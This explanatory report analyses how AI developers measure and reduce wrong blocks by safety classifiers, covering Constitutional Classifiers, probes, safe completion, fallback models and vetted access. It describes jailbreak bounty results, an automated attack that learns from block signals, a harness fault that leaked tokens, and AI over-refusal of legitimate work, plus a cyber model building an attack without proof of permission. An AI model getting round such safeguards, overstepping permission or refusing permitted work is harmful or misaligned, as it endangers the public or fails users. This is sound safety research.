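Developers can also measure blocks in real traffic, which includes unusual requests that benchmark authors never think of. Someone has to decide which blocks were wrong, but when misuse is very rare, nearly every block is an error, so the overall block rate is a fair estimate of the false positive rate.

Users' reactions can distort the measured rate of over-restriction. Biologists who expect to be blocked may stop asking, so the recorded rate falls even though they are getting no more help than before. Someone who rephrases a blocked question five times pushes the rate up.

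The figure also depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges and the errors are independent. Then:

chance of at least one false block in n exchanges = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

If a safeguard wrongly blocks one in 2,000 exchanges, the chance of at least one false block is about 1% in a session of 20 exchanges, about 9.5% for a user who has 200 exchanges in a month, and about 39% for an agent that makes 1,000 calls to the model during one long task. A developer could truthfully advertise the one-in-2,000 rate even if nearly one in ten users with 200 exchanges a month met a false block each month.

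Rates per session can understate how many users are affected. According to the training company Data Science Dojo, Anthropic put fallbacks for Fable 5 at fewer than 5% of sessions. If the rate were 5% and sessions were independent, a user would have about a 40% chance of at least one fallback in ten sessions.

In practice the errors are not independent. A classifier that mistakes a virologist's question for weapons research today will probably do so again tomorrow. The next table keeps the average at 0.05% but concentrates the errors on fewer people, assuming that everyone has 200 exchanges a month:

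| Who gets the false blocks | Their rate per exchange | Share of all users with at least one a month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 1 user in 100 | 5% | about 1% |
| 1 user in 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |

In the last row, a safeguard blocks half of the requests from one small profession and none from anyone else. Its average is no worse than in the first row, and its rate per user looks about 95 times better. The developer would not see the problem in either figure, but would see it in rates for each field of work, even imprecise ones. The affected group would send about 1,000 of every million exchanges, which is enough to detect a 50% block rate.

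A restriction that affects a small share of a model's total traffic can affect a much larger share of some organisations' requests. Anthropic estimated that a restriction on Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI affected around 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in under 0.1% of organisations, according to Data Science Dojo. If those organisations made up 0.1% of the total and sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have affected about 3%. Anthropic intended to restrict this work, so these were not necessarily errors.

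The restriction also made answers less useful without notice to the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the low rate understates the damage because many more people may suspect that their answer was deliberately weakened. A count of blocks would not include this harm. The argument is plausible, but its figures for how many users might worry are hypothetical.

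### Harmful and harmless requests side by side

A low rate of over-refusal is good news only if the system still stops harmful requests, which DeepSeek-R1-7B often failed to do in the audit of 21 models. Anthropic reports both kinds of result in its system card for Fable 5.1, using the same policy areas and languages for both. "Developer interface" here means the model without a system prompt, and claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat service:

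| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly, developer interface | The same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, developer interface | The same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

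On the developer interface, Fable 5.1 has the best result for harmless requests and the worst for harmful ones. Either figure alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the model is more permissive than its predecessors, and not necessarily better at telling the two apart. On claude.ai, however, it improves on Fable 5 by refusing fewer harmless requests while doing as well on harmful ones.

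In the paired figures for Fable 5.1, the claude.ai system prompt cuts harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47% but raises refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. If ten requests in a million were harmful and the rest resembled the harmless test prompts, the system prompt would add about 7,000 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. But those test prompts all concern sensitive subjects. If only 1 in 100 real requests did, and the model never refused the others, the number of needless refusals per harmful answer prevented would be about 70.

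These tests left out the classifiers, so the 0% means only that the model itself refused none of the harmless test requests. The classifiers could still block harmless requests from customers. A fuller table would include both measurements repeated with every layer switched on.

The harmless requests in these tests are also single questions, although some of the system prompt's largest effects appear in longer conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without the system prompt and 94% with it. Anthropic does not report a matching refusal rate for long, harmless conversations on the same subject, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that gain came from the model being more cautious with people who only wanted to talk.

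## Classifiers that screen conversations

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to reduce both misuse and the blocking of harmless requests. They screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described one version in early 2025 and another in January 2026, and published refusal rates, compute use and attack results for both.

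### The first version

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons allows high-school chemistry and information about common medicines. It forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or producing them in bulk.

A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for the categories on the list. The team then had this material translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers would see the same content in many forms. They added ordinary harmless conversations and trained two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate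 passes a threshold, the answer stops.

The harmless half of the list also makes the classifiers more secure. A classifier trained on little harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the developer must raise the threshold to avoid blocking it, which lets more attacks through. Training data from the harmless half improved attack detection by over 40%.

Sharma and colleagues tested the system on machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant in its February 2025 announcement. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

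In a bounty programme offering up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype of the classifiers. Nobody found a jailbreak that made it answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so the best evidence of robustness came from a system too restrictive to sell. The low refusal rate came from a later system, which covered only chemical weapons and which these participants never attacked. When the team applied its improved methods to the prototype's broader subject matter, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

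Anthropic partly filled this gap in February 2025 by inviting anyone to attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. By its count, 339 serious participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have repaired them.

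One apparent universal jailbreak in the earlier bounty turned out to depend on a fault in the software around the classifier. The fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### What a partial defence is worth

Sharma and colleagues estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a project in which every step must succeed. With an unrestricted model, they assume a 95% chance of success at each step. With the classifiers, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail 40% of the time, and that half the detail gives a 50% chance of success:

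chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

| Steps | Unrestricted model | With classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | about 3-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |

The 60% comes from the most successful participant in the bounty programme, so it is probably too high for a typical attacker. But in the model, an attacker who fails at a step can never try it again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking more questions. The classifiers' benefit would then be much smaller, especially for short projects.

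### Reading the question and answer together

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that beat the first version because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. An answer that looks innocent alone may be plainly harmful when read with the question that prompted it. The team therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then keeps checking the whole exchange as the answer grows.

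This change roughly halved both refusals and serious weaknesses per attempt. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to process every answer.

### Why the first stage can be oversensitive

To cut this cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and a better one examines only what the first finds suspicious. The first classifier was about a third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. An escalated user notices nothing unless the second classifier also objects:

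share of harmless traffic refused = share escalated × share of escalated traffic that the second stage refuses

The two-stage system refused 0.036% of production traffic. In a million exchanges, the first stage would escalate about 100,000 and the second would refuse about 360 of them. If the first stage refused exchanges instead of escalating them, it would refuse all 100,000.

A cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it, whereas any one filter in a stack can block a request. A cascade therefore produces fewer false positives but misses more attacks, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the better classifier. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%. The first stage needs a low threshold for flagging, so Cunningham and colleagues chose one that flagged the vast majority of attacks in their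 internal test sets.

If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33, and running the second on a tenth of traffic adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43 units instead of 1. The actual system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because the newer second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold on its own.

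### Linear probes

About 77% of the remaining cost came from the first stage, which had to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. As Claude processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here, a is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this sum. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, the team estimates that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

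One token can get a high score by accident, so in training the probe averages the scores of the latest 16:

smoothed score = (sum of the latest 16 values of z) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each. That token alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average score of about −1.4 gives 20%. A passage that is harmful throughout would raise all 16 scores and still trigger the probe. In live use, the team replaced this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

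Training the probe raised another problem. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat those openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token by its smoothed score:

weight of a token = e^(its smoothed score) / (sum of e^(smoothed score) over all tokens)

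High-scoring tokens contribute most to this sum. The probe is therefore barely penalized for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation, but heavily penalized for confidently flagging any part of a harmless one. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human attackers, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores beat either one alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The team chose the best weighting using the same attacks it tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

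### The final system

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A low score from the classifier can therefore outweigh a slightly raised score from the probe. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a "shadow deployment", scoring real conversations without acting on the scores, and it flagged 0.05% of them. The system needed about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

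Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. Nobody in the programme found an attack that got it to answer all eight.

The next table compares the four systems in Cunningham and colleagues' study. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report on the assumption that weaknesses turn up independently and at a constant rate.

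| System | Cost, first design = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses / attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
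| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

### Whether the final system is more robust

All four intervals overlap, which does not rule out a real difference, but direct comparisons are also inconclusive. If the first and final designs were equally weak, a gap at least this large in favour of the final one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. For the first design and the exchange classifier, the probability is about 25%.

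The three newer systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A gap this favourable would occur by chance 4% to 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that judging questions and answers together helps, but it does not show which of the newer systems is most robust.

The tests also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably made the testers more effective. The team also paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, so testers may have put less effort into attacks that would count as serious but not universal. The systems guarded different Claude models too, though the team doubts this mattered much.

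No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got past the two-stage cascade and drew answers to every question as detailed as an unrestricted model's, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty programme, so it is weak evidence that the system would withstand such experts.

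Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that UK AISI announced in February 2026, also succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI believes it was the first automated attack to do so. UK AISI says the defence had withstood 3,700 hours of human attacks. That figure matches the 2025 public test, so the result may not apply to the final system. The attacker needs to see only whether the system blocks an input, so the method is hard to prevent by keeping the classifier's workings secret. But the attacker has to trigger some blocks to learn from them, which gives the developer a chance to notice the account.

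The evidence on cost is much stronger than the evidence on robustness, which depends on a handful of discoveries. The 40-fold saving lets a developer screen every conversation for very little money.

### Whether it blocks less legitimate work

Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures come from different systems tested on different traffic, and the earlier system covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own implementation of the older design with a broader set of rules, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that baseline, the drop is about 32%. The final system refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade (0.050% compared with 0.036%), so its main advantage over the cascade is that it uses less compute.

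The summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the study measured the share of all traffic that the system flagged, which includes any real attempts to get help with weapons. If half the flagged exchanges were attacks, the system would wrongly block only about 0.025% of traffic. Since misuse is rare, 0.05% is still a reasonable upper estimate of the average.

That average says little about chemists. Sharma and colleagues tested the first version on 1,000 conversations about chemistry from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked 3.4% of them in addition to those the model itself refused. This was about nine times the increase in ordinary traffic. On test questions, the rate depended heavily on difficulty:

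| Harmless chemistry material | Blocked by the first version |
|---|---|
| Exam questions from MMLU | 1.5% |
| Graduate-level questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so the errors came partly from the classifiers' poor understanding of advanced chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues do not give matching figures for the final system. Those figures would be useful because they found that the probe flagged more harmless science, though the second stage may correct many of those errors.

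This approach also suits weapons of mass destruction. Few people need detailed help with nerve agents, so a classifier can forbid a narrow list of content without blocking most chemistry questions. A wider list affects many more people. Anthropic's much broader biology safeguards for Fable 5 caught so many ordinary questions that the company could later cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

### A similar cascade for cyberattacks

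Kramár and colleagues used their cyberattack probe as the first stage of a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above the upper one. A Gemini model decides the cases in between. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, this probe can block a request on its own, so a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold is blocked without further review.

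The best combination sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone, by the team's weighted measure, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. As at Anthropic, the two parts had different weaknesses:

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |
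| Wrongly flagged: harmless security questions that resemble attacks | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Wrongly flagged: longer harmless conversations about security | 11.48% | 19.67% |

These error rates are not comparable with Anthropic's far lower 0.05%. Google's team chose harmless questions that were hard to tell from attacks, while Anthropic used all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. A fair comparison would need Anthropic's rate for legitimate work on toxins and pathogens.

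The Google figures also reflect how the team chose its thresholds. It counted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as the rate on harmless security questions, so programmers in general get few wrong blocks and security specialists get many more. The team also reports that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

Probes often do worse on kinds of input missing from their training data. Google's simple probe, which missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, averaged over the whole text, so harmless passages diluted the signal. The newer design averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, but this gives it more chances to raise a false alarm in a long document.

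*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests another remedy, which adds a 29-token classification prompt after the user's message and applies the probe to the model's activations at the end of that prompt. This consistently improved detection on test sets not used to train the probe. Naming the real categories, malicious and benign, helped most when the probe had to keep false positives very low. The extra prompt adds little computation because the model reuses its existing processing of the user's message.

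### Classifiers for many kinds of harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, extends the constitutional method from weapons to 46 policy areas with 2,940 subcategories. Anyone can download the classifier, which screens only the user's request. For every harmful subcategory, the company generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. A pair might be a request to write a phishing email and a request for help teaching staff to recognise one. Because the alarming words appear in both prompts, the classifier has to learn to tell them apart by purpose.

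Across seven public test sets, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its makers attribute most of the apparent misses to labeling errors in the test sets, which is plausible but rests on their own review. The larger version wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. The rate is probably lower in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline questions, but if it were the same, the classifier would wrongly block one in every 29 harmless requests.

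### Judging the coming answer

Li and Zhan built OutGuard to avoid blocking questions that the model would have refused or answered safely anyway. It uses the activations of models that handle both images and text to predict, before an answer is finished, whether it will be harmful. Its training data labels a request as unsafe only if the answer was harmful, so a harmful request that led to a refusal or a warning counts as safe. OutGuard trains a small classifier for each layer of the model and takes a majority vote of those that perform well.

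Li and Zhan compared OutGuard with several other guards, including LoD, which they tested in its original form and after retraining it on the same labels as OutGuard. These are the results for LLaVA 1.6, an open model:

| Guard | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| LoD, original | 0.29% | 62.54% |
| LoD, retrained on labels for answers | 9.48% | 11.24% |
| OutGuard | 5.50% | 7.49% |

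Most of the drop in wrong blocks came from the new labels. The original LoD was designed to detect harmful requests, so the test counted blocks as errors even when LoD was meant to make them. Retraining also made it miss many more unsafe cases. OutGuard did better than the retrained version in both columns, which is stronger evidence for its design than the comparison with the original.

OutGuard did much worse on XSTest's harmless questions that only sound dangerous, which Li and Zhan had paired with matching images. It blocked 58.4% of them with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen 3.5, another open model. The other guards blocked between 70.8% and 100%. A guard that really judged answers should allow nearly all these questions, because a good answer to any of them is harmless. OutGuard's harmless training questions were everyday questions about pictures, so they probably included too few that sound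 alarming. Anthropic's list of harmless topics and HaloGuard's paired prompts supply such examples.

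## Partial answers, weaker models and access for vetted users

Even good classifiers block some harmless requests, so developers also try to make each block less disruptive. They can have the model answer part of the request, pass the request to a weaker model, or loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the need for it with two questions that ask for the same electrical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model, which had learned to decide whether a request was harmful, fully answered the more technically worded question and flatly refused the blunter one.

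Safe completion makes the content of the answer decisive. The model first learns from examples that reason about OpenAI's written policy and then choose a full answer, a general answer without the restricted detail, or a refusal with a reason and some safer alternatives. In the second stage, the model produces its own answers and AI graders score them:

reward = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation makes s zero, so the answer earns nothing however helpful it is. Safer alternatives count as help, so the model can still earn a reward when it may not give the user what they asked for. The scores below are invented:

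| Reply to a dual-use question | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The last reply breaks the policy but still gets the highest overall score. The general explanation would score higher only if the grader gave the more detailed one a safety score below 0.67. The method therefore discourages severe violations much more strongly than minor ones.

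OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Its models used to refuse anything that resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, they should refuse answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, but they may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

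### What the tests found

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The first was between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and the second was between o3 and GPT-5. An AI grader judged answers to about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour:

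| Human reviewers' verdict | Smaller model, refusal training | Smaller model, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer rated the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first comparison is the better evidence, because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than o3. In the first comparison, the AI grader found that safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. Safety on openly malicious prompts stayed about the same overall, but got slightly worse on prompts about illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild.

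The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts, partly because of how the scale works. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety information scores 2 and concrete alternatives score 3, so a model that has learned to offer alternatives will score higher even if nobody wanted them. The smaller gains on harmless and dual-use prompts are better evidence about over-restriction.

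Biology is a harder test, since a seemingly ordinary question can call for a dangerous answer. On 620 biology prompts, the smaller model became about half a point more helpful with no loss of safety. Among the unsafe answers, the share that could cause moderate or high harm was 42.7% for o3 and 14.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the number that could cause such harm fell proportionally more than the share did. But the prompts came from a fixed set, so the results don't show how well safe completion resists jailbreaks.

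GPT-5's partial answer to the firework question also had a drawback for legitimate users. The model withheld the figures and suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and a circuit template with no numbers in it, so a licensed technician would still have to look the figures up. Safe completion removed the inconsistency between the answers to the two wordings, in this case by restricting both.

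### When a partial answer helps an attacker

A general answer is safe only if the details it leaves out are the hard part. Most people know roughly how a car thief gets into a car, so an overview adds little. But someone planning a biological attack might be stuck on which approach to take, and a broad overview could settle that. OpenAI's policy counts supplying ideas as a way of facilitating harm. However, a grader can penalise a dangerous idea only if it recognises it, and if it doesn't, training will reward the model for giving a helpful answer.

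Partial answers also give the user more to ask about next than a flat refusal does. If one in 50 partial answers contains too much detail, someone who asks 100 related questions will get about two that do.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves the refusal but steers the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives, without the partial answer that safe completion gives. This suits requests that should get no help, but a user with a dual-use request doesn't get the general information that made safe completion attractive.

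OpenAI also uses classifiers alongside safe completion. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. A classifier may flag the chat and stop it. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit but offers a program that checks for vulnerable versions and rules for spotting attacks in a server's records. That help would be enough for many site owners, but not for a tester who has to prove that a fix works.

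### How users judge partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 question-and-reply pairs. Replies that gave general information without actionable detail did best, reducing negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The users' actual motives made almost no difference.

The nine language models in the study rarely gave such answers. Six reward models, AI graders used in training, also scored them too low. Training a chatbot with one of these graders may therefore teach it to avoid the kind of restricted answer people like best.

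Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should work on how models refuse rather than on detecting intent. This is sensible for user experience, but it does not follow for safety, because the study measured how people felt about a reply and not what they could do with it. A chemist, for example, may appreciate a friendly overview and still lack the figure needed for an experiment.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

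Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 automatically handles it instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Fallback also applies to suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic considers fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may still decline.

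The cost rule needs two changes to cover fallback:

cost of a wrong block = value of the strong model's answer − value of the weaker model's answer

harm prevented by a correct block = harm with the strong model − harm with the weaker model

Suppose the strong model's answer is worth 10 units to a legitimate user and the weaker model's is worth 9. Refusing that user loses 10 units, while switching them to the weaker model loses only 1. If a malicious user could do 1,000 units of harm with the strong model and none with the weaker one, refusing is better than answering with the strong model when the chance of misuse exceeds about 1%, and switching to the weaker model is better when it exceeds about 0.1%.

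But if the weaker model enables 900 of those 1,000 units of harm, falling back prevents only 100, and the threshold returns to about 1%. Fallback protects people only where the weaker model enables clearly less harm. In a dual-use field, such a model is usually also less useful for legitimate work.

### Work that needs the strongest model

A patient asking about a lab result probably loses little when the system falls back to a weaker model, but a research biologist may lose most of what makes the stronger model worth using. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

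Anthropic's own tests suggest how large that difference is in biology. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, its scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Opus 5 later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5 also lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability.

Long agent tasks are another weak point, because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a task has 500 steps, all of which must succeed. A strong model that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time will finish the task about 61% of the time. If a weaker model that succeeds 99% of the time handles 100 of those steps, the figure falls to about 25%. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes would lose less. Still, Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity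 of the task, so falling back to a weaker model should affect the results of a week of programming more than the answer to a single question.

### Telling the user

Users who know about a fallback can check the answer more carefully, reword the question or apply for wider access. Otherwise, they may wrongly conclude that the stronger model cannot do the task. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses. Without such a record, a laboratory could attribute a change in its results to the data when a change of model caused it.

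Notices also help attackers. UK AISI's automated jailbreaking method requires only a signal of whether the system blocked an input, and a fallback notice provides one. Omitting the notice would make such attacks harder, but attackers could often still detect the fallback from the quality of the answers, and legitimate users would be unsure which model had replied. Anthropic faced distrust of this kind when it restricted Fable 5's help with AI development without telling affected users.

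### What vetting adds

Unlike partial answers and fallbacks, trusted access gives the developer information about the sender that the text lacks. Its effect on the chance of misuse follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of misuse after vetting = odds before × (share of malicious users who pass / share of legitimate users who pass)

In the earlier example, 100 people send the same message and 5 of them mean harm. Suppose all of them apply for access, and the checks admit 90% of the legitimate users and 2% of the malicious ones. The odds of misuse fall from 5 to 95 to about 1 to 855. Without vetting, the developer should answer only if a miss is less than 19 times as bad as a wrong block, but it can answer users who have passed the checks if a miss is up to about 855 times as bad.

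That is a large gain for penetration testing, but it is far too small for a harm a million times as bad as a wrong block. This is a good reason to keep some requests blocked even for vetted users.

### Programmes for security work

OpenAI started before Anthropic and admitted more people. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced its programme in February 2026. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that by April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At that time only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number at about 200 in June.

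Both companies now divide access into tiers. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
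| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live photograph. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Red Team Access takes two weeks or more and requires evidence of professional work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and several other activities in every tier, and its biology safeguards stay on.

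The programmes differ mainly in which models they open to individuals. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in all three tiers, although users on its cheapest paid plan must buy extra credits for it. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users. It says it loosens those on GPT-6.2 Astra only under Red, for which individuals cannot normally apply. Anthropic began with the narrower programme, but it now offers independent defenders the more capable of its models.

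Approval for a lower tier may change little for the riskiest tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
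| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused requests because of its own training. OpenAI had to train a separate model to get past these refusals. The test consists of requests that OpenAI intends mainly for Red users, so 2% is not a fair measure of Blue's value for ordinary defence. The result still matters to defenders who expect approval to end refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

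Vetting a person also does not establish who owns the system they want to test. In OpenAI's example from May, a user asked for an attack on a named live website without including proof of permission. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered a defensive check instead, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local copy. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI relies partly on legal attestations. These promises make abuse easier to punish, but the model cannot check them.

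According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained a later model to stay within the limits that researchers set. This should help keep an agent on its assigned target, but it cannot help when the user lies about which targets are permitted.

### Programmes for the life sciences

Access is much narrower in biology. Anthropic planned in June 2026 to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. R&D World reported that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, began as an invitation-only scheme for US organisations. Anthropic says it has enrolled the first participants but doesn't say how many. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

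Professional biologists and drug developers have to use Opus-class models for their work until they are approved to use Fable. Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists, but these do not include access to Fable for biology or drug development.

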